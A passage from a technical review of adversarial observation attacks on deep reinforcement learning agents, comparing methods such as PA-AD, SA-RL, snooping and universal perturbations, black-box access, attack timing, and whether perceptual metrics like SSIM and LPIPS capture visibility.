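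The actor pushes as far as the radius allows because stopping short never helps the attacker. If the policy in all other states is held fixed, moving one state's action probabilities along a straight line raises the return the whole way, lowers it the whole way or leaves it unchanged, so a change that hurts the agent hurts it more when taken further. Sun and colleagues prove from this that some optimal attack always lies on the outer edge of what the attacker can reach. The director therefore only has to search that edge, which makes its learning problem much smaller.

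### One sign step, well aimed

The main experiments used FGSM as the actor. The table below gives results, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for five of the seven games on which Sun and colleagues tested DQN agents. The FGSM column shows the original 2017 attack on the preferred action.

| Game | ℓ∞ radius | No attack | FGSM | Lowest Q-value, ten iterations | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
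| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 30 | 88 | 202 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |

FGSM and PA-AD had the same norm, radius and access to the network, and each took a single sign step per frame. PA-AD did more damage because it chose a better direction for that step, so a sign-only attack isn't necessarily weak. PA-AD also did more damage than the attacks that took ten iterations per frame. Agents had their lowest return under PA-AD in all 13 tests, though two were nearly ties. Six of the 13 tests used A2C, a close relative of A3C.

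Planning ahead may explain only part of the gain. The director learns from what the agent actually does, so it also learns which target actions a single sign step can reach at a small radius. An attacker without foresight could try one sign step towards every action and keep the result with the lowest Q-value. Comparing PA-AD with that attacker would show how much of the gain comes from planning, but none of the rival attacks worked that way.

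The Atari results also have limited practical relevance because the radii were so small. In 12 of the 13 tests the radius was below one grey level, and in Pong it was about a twentieth of one. Rounding to 8 bits would remove such perturbations.

On robots the radii were the customary ones, and the agents were ordinary PPO agents. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Robot | Inputs | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
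|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both planners did more damage than either myopic attack on every robot. PA-AD's largest lead over SA-RL was on Ant, the robot with the most inputs, as we would expect if SA-RL struggles with many of them. SA-RL did better on HalfCheetah, so PA-AD did not find the worst case at least on that robot.

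### Agents trained to resist a planner

Zhang and colleagues also used their attacker for training, in a scheme called ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries). The agent and the attacker take turns training, each against the current version of the other. The most robust form of ATLA added memory and the SA-PPO penalty. On Ant, its return was 5,359 without an attack and 3,765 under SA-RL, compared with −872 for an ordinary agent under SA-RL. PA-AD then cut the same method's return to 220.

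Sun and colleagues repeated the scheme with PA-AD as the training attacker. On Hopper, the choice of test decides which of the two methods looks better:

| Attacker used in training | No attack | Tested with SA-RL | Tested with PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| PA-AD | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |

Each agent did better against the attacker it had trained against. When we compare the lower of each agent's two results, the agent trained against PA-AD leads by 1,529 to 1,232, a much smaller lead than in the PA-AD column.

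Robustly trained Atari agents were hard to push into a different action, so Sun and colleagues gave every attack, including PA-AD, 30 steps of PGD instead of a single sign step. A DQN agent trained with Radial scored 39,102 on RoadRunner. At a radius of 3/255, an attack on its preferred action reduced this to 9,808, and PA-AD reduced it to 1,366. On BankHeist, an SA-DQN agent scored 1,237 both without an attack and under PA-AD at 1/255. At that radius almost no allowed perturbation could change this agent's action, so planning over the episode gained the attacker nothing.

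### When the attacker fails to learn

An optimal formulation doesn't guarantee a strong attack. SA-RL did less damage than one-step FGSM in all 13 Atari tests, and in Pong and Freeway it barely lowered the score. If SA-RL had been the only test, those agents would have looked almost perfectly robust.

Training an attacker can also fail on very small problems. In MountainCar, the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill, the agent sees only two numbers and the lowest possible return is −200. With the same amount of training, SA-RL brought a DQN agent down to −128 and PA-AD to −199.45. Sun and colleagues blame the sparse rewards, which give an attacker little information about which perturbations were useful.

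How much an attacker gains depends a lot on its training settings, such as the learning rates. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings on Walker2d. Only one SA-RL attacker brought the agent's return below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the 4,472 it scored without an attack. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers brought it below 2,000. Someone who tried ten of the 216 combinations at random would have about a 5% chance of finding an SA-RL attacker that strong and an almost 90% chance of finding such a PA-AD attacker.

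Researchers therefore train many attackers and report the lowest return. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 for each agent, but Robust Sarsa still did more damage than SA-RL in 5 of their 28 comparisons. A perfect planner would do at least as much damage as a myopic attack with the same radius, so where Robust Sarsa clearly did more, SA-RL's training had not found the best attack.

### What 2,328 attackers found

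In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a much larger search. They tested eight training methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, using 2,328 attackers for each method on each robot: 1,296 from PA-AD, 600 from SA-RL and 432 from Robust Sarsa. The attackers covered 776 combinations of settings, with three random seeds for each combination. Each attacker faced the agent for 1,000 episodes.

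Evaluating one agent took about 1,382 CPU-hours, of which PA-AD used 935, SA-RL 275 and Robust Sarsa 172. The 24 evaluations together took about 33,000 CPU-hours, or nearly four years on a single processor. These totals exclude the compute used to train the agents and to choose which ones to test.

On HalfCheetah, all three attacks exposed the agent trained with WocaR-RL alone, which fell from 5,666 to −89 under SA-RL. (WocaR-RL trains an agent to prefer actions with a good estimated worst case.) The attacks disagree, however, about the agents based on Radial:

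| HalfCheetah agent | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |
| Radial with the SA penalty | 5,272 | 4,614 | 4,620 | 4,780 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |

RaC-Radial, one of the paper's new methods, adjusts the weight on robustness during training. It ranks first of the three methods under Robust Sarsa, second under PA-AD and last under SA-RL. Testing with Robust Sarsa alone would have shown an improvement over both older methods, but by lowest return RaC-Radial is the least robust of the three, 300 points behind plain Radial.

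Robust Sarsa, the only myopic attack in the study, produced the lowest return for 13 of the 24 agents, compared with 8 for SA-RL and 3 for PA-AD. Many of the margins were negligible, such as 4,028 against 4,033 for plain Radial, but some were larger. The WocaR-RL agent's return on Hopper fell to 596 under Robust Sarsa, compared with 727 and 761 under the two planning attacks. Robust Sarsa also used an eighth of the computing time. An attack that is easier to train can therefore reduce return more than attacks that plan, despite the theoretical advantage of planning.

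Two choices in the evaluation make the agents look better than they otherwise might. Andam and colleagues first discarded agents that did poorly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, then reported the most robust remaining agent. Zhang and colleagues had instead trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness, which is a better measure of what the method usually produces.

The other choice is which average to report. Andam and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the returns. If an attacked robot scored 4,800 in 80% of its episodes and 0 in the rest, its ordinary mean would be 3,840, but its interquartile mean would still be 4,800. Outliers affect this measure less, but in a robustness test they may be crashes. The spread of some agents' results suggests that this matters. On Walker2d, for example, RaC-Radial had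 an interquartile mean of 4,849 under Robust Sarsa, with a standard deviation of 2,002.

### An upper bound on the worst case

Whatever return an attack reaches, the worst case is at least that bad, apart from sampling error. If J* is the agent's return under the best possible attacker, then

J* ≤ the lowest return under any attack tried

For the RaC-Radial agent on HalfCheetah, this bound is 3,728 in the evaluation, measured by the interquartile mean. Testing more attackers can lower the bound but not raise it, and cannot establish how far below it J* lies.

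The bound is exact when an attack reaches the lowest score a game allows. PA-AD reached that minimum in Pong, −21, so no attack at that radius or a larger one can lower that agent's score further. Robot control tasks rarely have such a minimum, so PA-AD's −2,580 on Ant might be close to the worst case or far from it.

Testing an agent against more attackers of the same kind may not help, because they can all miss the same weakness. On Walker2d, Andam and colleagues tested RaC-Mono, a method that tries to improve the worst case with every update. The 1,032 attackers from Robust Sarsa and SA-RL never brought its return below 2,667, but PA-AD reduced it to 1,603.

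## How do the attacker's access, speed and timing affect the result?

Most of the attacks described so far assume an attacker who has the agent's weights, reads the true state, overwrites what the agent receives at every step, and has as much time as the computation takes. Removing one of these privileges can't make the best possible attack stronger, because an attacker who has the privilege can choose not to use it. Testing without it can, however, show whether an agent's failure depends on it.

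### Attacking without the weights

In 2017, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* tested two attackers who didn't have the target's weights. Both could try a *transfer attack*, in which they trained their own agents on the same game and computed FGSM perturbations on those, hoping the perturbations would also fool the target. One attacker knew the target's training algorithm, settings and architecture, but not its random starting weights. The other didn't know the algorithm or settings either. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less, but in most games even the second attacker cut the return significantly, especially at larger radii.

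The ℓ1 attacks were almost as effective when transferred between algorithms. The false ball in Pong suggests why, since any agent that tracks the ball may follow a second one, whatever its weights.

These attackers still needed the game itself. Inkawhich and colleagues' *snooping attacks* of 2019 do without it. The attacker can alter the frames but otherwise only eavesdrops, and trains a substitute network on whatever signals are available:

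- With frames alone, the network predicts the next frame. The agent's moves are visible there, so the network indirectly learns how the agent behaves.
- With frames and rewards, it predicts the return from each frame.
- With frames and actions, it predicts the agent's next action and so imitates the agent.

The attacker then computes a one-step perturbation on the substitute. Against DQN and PPO agents for four Atari games, perturbations computed on the imitator did about as much damage as those computed on an agent trained on the game itself. The return predictor generally needed a larger radius, and the frame predictor was usually weaker than the imitator. Inkawhich and colleagues had trained all the targets with random noise, so sensitivity to noise alone is unlikely to explain the failures.

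They also found that an iterative attack was not much better than a single-step one. They suggest that the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute network. This weakens the case for replacing FGSM with PGD when the attacker doesn't have the agent's weights.

### Recent tests with limited access

"Black-box" attacks can still require extensive access to the agent. Xiao, Pan and colleagues, in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), estimated gradients by raising and lowering one pixel at a time and observing the agent's output. This takes 14,112 queries for a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, which they cut to between about 1,200 and 6,100 by sampling pixels near those with large gradients. The attack in Yu and Sun's *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) needs no substitute model, but the attacker must know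 which action the agent ranks worst, which can't be learned by watching the agent play.

In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) make all their queries to the agent before the attack, while training a network to generate perturbations. A critic that estimates the agent's return under attack guides the training. For the robot tasks, training takes 160,000 steps in the real environment and 800,000 queries. The next table gives returns at a radius of 8/255 for agents that see images. Square is a black-box random search that makes 202 queries per step.

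| Task | No attack | MAD (white-box) | PA-AD (white-box) | Square | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 29 | 147 | 183 | 2 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 26 | 45 | 871 | 0.3 |
| Pong | 21 | 15 | −21 | not reported | 3 |
| Freeway | 34 | 21 | 6 | not reported | 10 |

SEBA does more damage than the white-box attacks on the two robot tasks, so those attacks must not have reached the worst case. On Atari, PA-AD, which Huang and colleagues had to adapt for robots that see images, is stronger than SEBA. The Square column shows that a test using only that attack would reveal no weakness in the Reacher agent.

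SEBA's critic learns from attacked episodes, unlike Robust Sarsa's. When Huang and colleagues trained SEBA's critic on clean frames instead, the attack did less damage on another task, Walker Walk, where the agent's return under attack rose from 36 to 118.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, removed the queries altogether. Their attacker has 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a copy of the task, and tries to cause safety violations rather than a low return. The attack works as follows:

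1. Train a substitute agent in the copy, along with a network that scores how much an observation looks like the substitute's experience rather than the recordings.
2. Train another network on the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and an action.
3. At each step of the real task, use 25 sign-gradient steps to find a perturbation that would lead the substitute to a high-scoring next observation.
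4. Send that perturbation to the real agent.

The score does not use safety labels, so it measures departure from the recorded behaviour, which need not be dangerous. Even so, the attack caused more violations than every other attack with the same access in 12 of 15 combinations of task and radius. In seven of those, it also did better than attacks that used the target's own critics.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) tests attackers who target teams of agents but can't see their actions. Its Misalign attack trains a network to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations, then uses PGD to make those predictions as wrong as possible. Agents with inconsistent information should then fail to cooperate. Its Hadamard attack adds fixed patterns of +ε and −ε to the observations without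 reading them, and the patterns for any two agents are orthogonal.

In six of ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of these attacks matched or beat an imitator. In six scenarios from the combat game StarCraft, Misalign came close to a white-box attack in two, while Hadamard struggled to beat random noise in three. Ordinary agents therefore remain fragile even when the attacker lacks their weights, and sometimes when it lacks almost all other information, but a failed attack under such limits is weak evidence of robustness.

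### Keeping up with the game

A *universal perturbation* is a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every observation. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) computes one as follows:

1. Copy the agent's network and record one episode.
2. Keep the observations in which the choice of action matters most, judged by how much the softmaxed Q-values vary.
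3. For each observation where the current pattern doesn't yet change the action, find the smallest addition that does, add it to the pattern and clip the result to the radius.
4. Repeat until the pattern changes the action in 95% of the recorded observations or the search reaches its maximum number of rounds.

For Pong, preparing the pattern took between 11 and 138 seconds on average, depending on the agent and the version of the attack. Adding the finished pattern then took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with an average of 1.8 milliseconds to compute a new FGSM perturbation. The attacker still needs the weights, but only while preparing the pattern.

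Whether FGSM is too slow depends on the deadline. The 2021 paper calls it too slow because the agents took only about 0.6 milliseconds to choose an action, while Xiao and colleagues class it as real-time. The Atari agents received a new state every 67 milliseconds, so an attacker who could briefly delay each frame would have time for FGSM and even for ten steps of PGD, which take roughly 18 milliseconds.

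An attacker may also need access to the agent's memory. An Atari agent's input consists of four frames, and three are already stored when the newest arrives, so an attack that computes a new perturbation for all four would have to alter the stored frames too. One version of the universal attack avoids this by using the same pattern for every frame, so the attacker only has to alter each frame as it arrives.

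At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, the universal attacks and FGSM destroyed the performance of DQN, PPO and A2C agents on Breakout, Freeway and Pong, except for PPO on Freeway. FGSM was the most effective at smaller radii. Ordinary agents are therefore still vulnerable when the attacker has a strict time limit, though the attacker may need a larger radius.

The comparison between defences doesn't hold across different attacks. The table gives returns in Pong for two defended DQN agents. Visual Foresight, one of the defences, predicts the current frame from the previous three and acts on the prediction if the real frame would lead to a noticeably different decision. The "averaged gradient" attack is a universal version of FGSM that takes the sign of the average gradient over several recorded states.

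| Defence | Radius | FGSM | Universal perturbation | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Foresight | 0.01 | 21 | 0.7 | −21 |
| SA-DQN | 0.01 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Visual Foresight | 0.02 | 21 | 9.4 | −20.5 |
| SA-DQN | 0.02 | −14.6 | −20.6 | −21 |

Visual Foresight looks far better than SA-DQN under FGSM at 0.02 but far worse under the averaged gradient at 0.01. A likely reason is that the averaged gradient's universal pattern is already present in the earlier frames, so it also affects the prediction. FGSM's pattern changes from frame to frame, which makes it easier to detect.

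### Choosing when to attack

An attacker may want to act rarely, to save effort or avoid detection. In 2017, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* compared two ways to time such attacks against an A3C agent in Pong, using FGSM at a radius of 0.001. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 frames per episode, had little effect. Perturbing only when the agent's value function (its estimate of future return) exceeded 1.4 changed about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage.

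But a high value doesn't always mean that the next action matters. After an unreturnable shot in Pong, for example, the paddle's next move is irrelevant. Lin and colleagues proposed a more direct rule in 2017, which Inkawhich and colleagues write as

c(s) = max_a p(a) − min_a p(a)

where p(a) is the softmax of the Q-values. The attacker perturbs the observation only if c(s) is at least some threshold β. With the earlier Q-values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the gap is 0.13. If the ball is about to arrive and the values are 0.9, −0.5 and −0.9, the gap is 0.59. A threshold of 0.3 would pick out the second case.

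A snooping attacker who sees frames, actions and rewards, but not Q-values, can predict the next frame for each possible action, estimate the return from each, and attack when those estimates differ widely. This worked much better than random timing, but not as well as Lin and colleagues' rule with a substitute agent trained on the game.

A cap on the number of attacked steps adds a second budget to the radius. If δ_t is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

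‖δ_t‖ ≤ ε at every step, and δ_t ≠ 0 at no more than K steps

A result is hard to interpret without both the perturbation radius ε and the number of perturbations per episode K. An agent might withstand 100 perturbations per episode at one radius but fail under 200 at the same radius, or under 100 larger ones.

The cap also makes planning more important. Suppose the attacker can make only one perturbation, and a mistake now would lose the agent 2 points while a mistake later would lose it 5. An attacker following a threshold rule may use the perturbation now, while one that plans would wait. A learned adversary trained under a cap should have the number of perturbations left in its state and doing nothing among its actions.

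In a team, the number of attacked agents is a similar budget. Andam and colleagues chose to attack the agents whose observations were easiest to predict from their teammates' observations. This increased the Hadamard attack's damage, compared with choosing agents at random, by an average of 11.5% of the normal return in the food-gathering tasks and by about 6% in warehouse and StarCraft tasks.

### Changing the environment instead of the image

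An attacker might alter a digital observation by infecting the image-processing software or intercepting a wireless link. Changing the environment needs no such access, which Xiao and colleagues argue makes it the more realistic risk. They changed the masses of a simulated robot's parts, or a road's friction and bumps, by up to 10% to steer agents towards a chosen failure. For the Hopper robot, a learned search came almost exactly to the target state (a distance of 0.0017, compared with 1.89 for random search). The learned search had a much smaller advantage over random search for HalfCheetah and for a simulated car.

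In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) let an attacker make up to three changes to the kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked before play began, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Every change had to be possible in normal play. The attack alters the environment rather than the agent's observations, so the agent sees the changed kitchen correctly.

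The attack uses the agent's gradients to estimate how much each object placement would reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions over a recorded game, then combines the most harmful placements. The table gives average scores on one kitchen layout, Cross.

| Training | No change | Random placement | Chosen placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 400 | 36 | 5 |
| Radial | 288 | 48 | 51 |
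| Varied starting kitchens | 392 | 173 | 91 |
| Wang and Liu's defence | 460 | 279 | 196 |

Random placement alone reduced the ordinary agent's score by 91%, whereas small random noise usually does little damage in tests of observation perturbations. Much of this loss therefore comes from unfamiliarity, which could arise without an attacker. Placements computed on other agents did more harm than random ones, so an attacker can do better than random placement without the target's weights.

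Radial, which trains against small norm-bounded perturbations, gave little protection. The Radial agent scored slightly higher with the objects the attack chose than with random ones, so the attack evidently missed placements that would have lowered the score further. Wang and Liu's defended agent still scored 196 under an attack computed against it, so the kitchen itself doesn't explain the low scores. Their defence first trains the agent to act much as before in altered kitchens, then continues reinforcement learning in a mixture of normal and altered ones.

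## Does a small norm mean that a person would not notice?

Researchers often justify a norm bound by arguing that a person would not notice such a small change. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, limits its perturbations of Atari frames to an ℓ2 norm of 1.5 and describes them as imperceptible to the human eye. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the agent sees four frames at once, this limit lets an attacker change every pixel value by about two grey levels, or turn two black pixels white. These changes have nearly the same norm (1.5 and 1.41) but look quite different.

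A change with a large norm can also be hard to see. Suppose a Pong paddle is two pixels wide and eight tall, and its brightness differs from the background by 0.6. Moving it one pixel sideways changes 16 pixels by 0.6 each, which gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.6 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.4. Few players would notice the move, although its ℓ∞ norm is 153 times the customary radius of 1/255. Noise of 8/255 on every pixel of the same frame has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.6, but it can be visible as grain on Pong's flat background.

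### What people see in photographs

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured how visible small image perturbations are. They showed online workers pairs of photographs, either identical or with one altered, and asked whether the two were the same. Each photograph appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs "different", compared with 7%, 11% and 39% of pairs with ℓ∞ perturbations of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels.

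Similarly, in a more recent survey, Redgrave and Czajka (2025, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*) found that people almost always missed the smallest changes but detected those of 4/255 and 8/255 fairly consistently. The Atari radii of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255 in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* therefore range from almost invisible to sometimes visible, at least on photographs. The 8/255 that SEBA used against image-based agents is harder to call imperceptible.

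Visibility also depends on which network the attacker has to fool. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) points out that visible artefacts appear when the network is robust and the attack has to work reliably. An attack that fools an ordinary agent invisibly could therefore become visible at the strength needed to fool a robustly trained one.

### How SSIM and LPIPS measure a difference

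SSIM (the structural similarity index) compares two images patch by patch and averages the results. For patches x and y, the usual formula is

SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂))

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance of the two patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the ratio stable, usually 6.5 and 58.5 when pixels run from 0 to 255. Identical images score 1.

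The formula reflects how noise stands out on a flat background. If random noise of ±8 levels leaves a patch's average brightness unchanged, the score is 58.5 / (64 + 58.5), or 0.48, on a perfectly flat patch and 0.98 on a textured patch with a standard deviation of 40 levels.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares how a neural network responds to the two images. The network, often an older image classifier called AlexNet, has already learned to recognise objects in photographs. The calculation runs as follows:

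1. Pass both images through the network and record its internal activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, and multiply each entry by a fixed weight.
4. Square the entries and add them up.
5. Average over all positions in the layer, then add the layers together.

Suppose the original image gives activations of (3, 4) at one position, which the second step scales to (0.6, 0.8). If the altered image gives (4, 3), the squared distance with weights of 1 is 0.08. If it gives (6, 8), the distance is 0, the same as for identical images, because the scaling removes overall strength. LPIPS can therefore give a low value to a change that mainly makes the activations stronger or weaker.

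The designers of LPIPS fitted its weights to a dataset in which people judged how similar distorted image patches looked (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023, *R-LPIPS*). Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights and take a square root at the end, so a distance of 0.5 in their work does not mean the same as 0.5 in the original LPIPS.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 and SSIM of 0.892 for attacks at 8/255. A harmless edit, cropping two pixels and resizing the image, gave an LPIPS of 0.074 and a lower SSIM. *RAID* (2025), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. Neither paper calls its perturbations invisible.

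### Using perceptual distance as the limit

An attacker can replace the norm bound with a limit on perceptual distance. This allows slight shifts and recolourings that an ℓ∞ bound would exclude, and it may rule out noise that the bound would allow.

Laidlaw and colleagues developed two such attacks on image classifiers. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) needs a counterpart to the sign step. If g is the gradient of the loss and J describes how the activations change with each pixel, the best small step is proportional to

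(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g

This favours pixel changes that raise the loss a lot but shift the activations only a little. The matrix is too large to invert directly, so the attack approximates the step with five rounds of a standard method for solving linear equations. If the image then exceeds the limit, the attack moves it back within it.

Their other attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), turns the limit into a penalty. It maximises

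loss − λ · max(0, distance − ε)

and makes λ ten times larger whenever the result ends up too far away.

One classifier seemed robust under the ℓ∞ limit but failed under PPGD's limit. It had been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, and it still classified 55.7% of images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack of 4 levels, whose changes people noticed 11% of the time. PPGD with a limit of 0.5 reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, although people noticed PPGD's changes only 9% of the time.

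Attacks on agents have so far used this idea more cautiously. One of the comparison attacks in *CIVA* (2026), a paper about agents that plan with learned world models, tries to lower the value of the agent's action while keeping the altered frame close to a prediction of the clean one. It can measure closeness with LPIPS, but it also takes sign steps and stays within a norm bound, so it can't shift an object by a pixel. The perceptual penalty discourages some perturbations within the bound but doesn't allow any outside it.

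### Where perceptual distance goes wrong

LPIPS uses a neural network, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Ghazanfari and colleagues searched for ℓ∞ noise of up to 0.05 that would make the LPIPS distance between a photograph and its altered copy as large as possible. Nearly all the altered photographs ended up more than 0.5 from the originals, a distance they take as visible. They call the noise nearly imperceptible, which is debatable, since 0.05 is almost 13 grey levels and people often noticed noise of 8 levels. But noise of 8 levels (8/255) also made LPIPS agree less with human judgements, by up to 15 percentage points for one type of distortion.

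The opposite error matters more for a robustness test, because an attacker can look for visible changes that score as small on the metric. Results from Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this happens. The table gives the share of altered images that people called "different" when both attacks had the same perceptual limit.

| Perceptual limit | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
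| 1 | 25% | 45% |

LPA was also the stronger attack. PPGD may not have used the full distance it was allowed, but changes made under the same perceptual limit clearly differed in visibility. Averaged over each attack and limit, AlexNet's distances tracked human judgements closely, with a correlation of 0.94. That correlation describes groups of images, but an attacker needs only individual images on which the distance and human judgement disagree.

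Game frames pose a further problem for LPIPS because its network learned from photographs, and the people whose judgements shaped the metric compared patches of photographs. An Atari frame is a small grey image with flat areas and a few sharp-edged objects. LPIPS also averages over positions, so removing a ball that covers four of a frame's 7,056 pixels may barely change the score, even though a player would consider the change enormous.

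### Ordinary image changes against an optimised attack

In 2023, Korkmaz used LPIPS to question whether norm-bounded attacks are the right test for agents. The study applied six simple changes to every frame an agent saw: adjusting brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating, shifting, changing the perspective, and adding artefacts like those from heavy image compression. None of these changes uses the agent's network. The agents had learned with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated Q-values. Each result is an average over ten runs.

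The comparison was with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Unlike FGSM and PGD, it has no fixed radius and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's decision:

minimise ‖ŝ − s‖ subject to argmax_a Q(ŝ, a) ≠ argmax_a Q(s, a)

A computer can't easily search under a condition that is either met or not met, so in practice the attacker minimises c · J(ŝ) + ‖ŝ − s‖. Here J is a loss that falls as the agent comes closer to choosing the wrong action, and c weights that loss relative to the size of the perturbation. The attack usually takes many gradient steps per frame.

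The table gives the normalised impact (0 for no loss, 1 for the largest possible loss), with the LPIPS distance in brackets.

| Game | Carlini-Wagner | Brightness and contrast | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.982 (0.066) | 0.966 (0.031) | 0.998 (0.040) |
| JamesBond | 0.451 (0.262) | 0.913 (0.011) | 0.865 (0.012) |
| Pong | 0.995 (0.613) | 1.000 (0.219) | 0.996 (0.014) |
| Riverraid | 0.928 (0.271) | 0.951 (0.215) | 0.968 (0.042) |
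| TimePilot | 0.567 (0.134) | 0.663 (0.105) | 0.624 (0.044) |

The perspective change did at least as much damage as the optimised attack in every game, at a smaller perceptual distance. Across the six simple changes and five games, the simple change had both higher impact and smaller distance than the optimised attack in 22 of 30 comparisons. Several of the differences in impact are tiny, but the pattern in the distances is strong.

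JamesBond has the widest gap, partly because the Carlini-Wagner attack did poorly there. That attack's impact has a standard error of 0.231, so the brightness change leads by only about two standard errors. An earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022), also casts doubt on the gap. It reports an impact of 0.038 when the attack computed a new perturbation for each JamesBond frame. A sparser variant, computed once in a different game and added to every frame, had an impact of 0.910 with the same ℓ2 limit. The JamesBond agent thus had a severe weakness within that limit that the frame-by-frame attack did not find. The nearest change of action is often harmless, so an attack that plans ahead would have been a fairer comparison for the brightness change.

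The simple changes may also have used feedback from the agent, though not its weights. Their settings differ between games (the rotation is 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 5 degrees in TimePilot, for instance), and Korkmaz may have chosen them by watching the score.

### Were the changes imperceptible?

Korkmaz describes the altered frames as visually imperceptible. Given the settings, this is plausible for some changes and very unlikely for others. In JamesBond, the brightness change multiplies each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by 0.9 and adds 20, so black becomes a very dark grey and white barely changes. A player might not notice, although the change is 20 times the usual ℓ∞ radius.

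The Riverraid setting multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275. If the software cuts off values outside the normal range, every pixel darker than 115 turns black and every pixel brighter than 220 turns white. TimePilot's setting is almost as extreme. The Pong setting turns a fairly dark grey of 90 into a light grey of 193. Anyone who saw the original and altered frames side by side would notice. The 5-degree rotation in TimePilot visibly tilts the image, moving the middle of each edge of an 84-by-84 frame by almost four pixels.

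A different problem with the blur in Pong is that it may have erased the ball. Korkmaz used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 block centred on it. An isolated ball of 2 by 2 pixels covers at most four of the nine pixels in any block, so the filter erases it. If Korkmaz filtered the frames after shrinking them, the impact of 1.0 may only mean that the agent could not see the ball. The blur's LPIPS distance is just 0.035.

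*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* also applied median filtering in Pong, as a defence, and the filter did little harm: a DQN agent scored 18.18 with it and 19.83 without it. The agent may have avoided the collapse seen under blur because the filter used a smaller neighbourhood or was applied before the frames were shrunk. Either way, that collapse isn't a general property of agents that play Pong.

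The distances for the Carlini-Wagner attack are also puzzling. The attack minimises a norm, so its changes should be faint, yet its LPIPS distance in Pong is 0.613, well above the average that *RAID* reports for noise of 32/255 on photographs. Faint noise may be very conspicuous on Pong's flat background, or LPIPS may overstate the effect of noise in images unlike those it was trained on. Without human judgements of these frames, we can't tell which explanation is right.

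### Does adversarial training make agents more fragile?

Korkmaz also argues that adversarially trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones. Korkmaz tested SA-DDQN and Radial agents, whose training limits how far small ℓ∞ perturbations can change their decisions. The table gives the impact of each change, with the settings from the earlier experiment.

| Game and change | SA-DDQN | Radial | Ordinary |
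|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| BankHeist, compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| BankHeist, blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| BankHeist, shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Pong, brightness and contrast | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Pong, compression artefacts | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Pong, blur | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |

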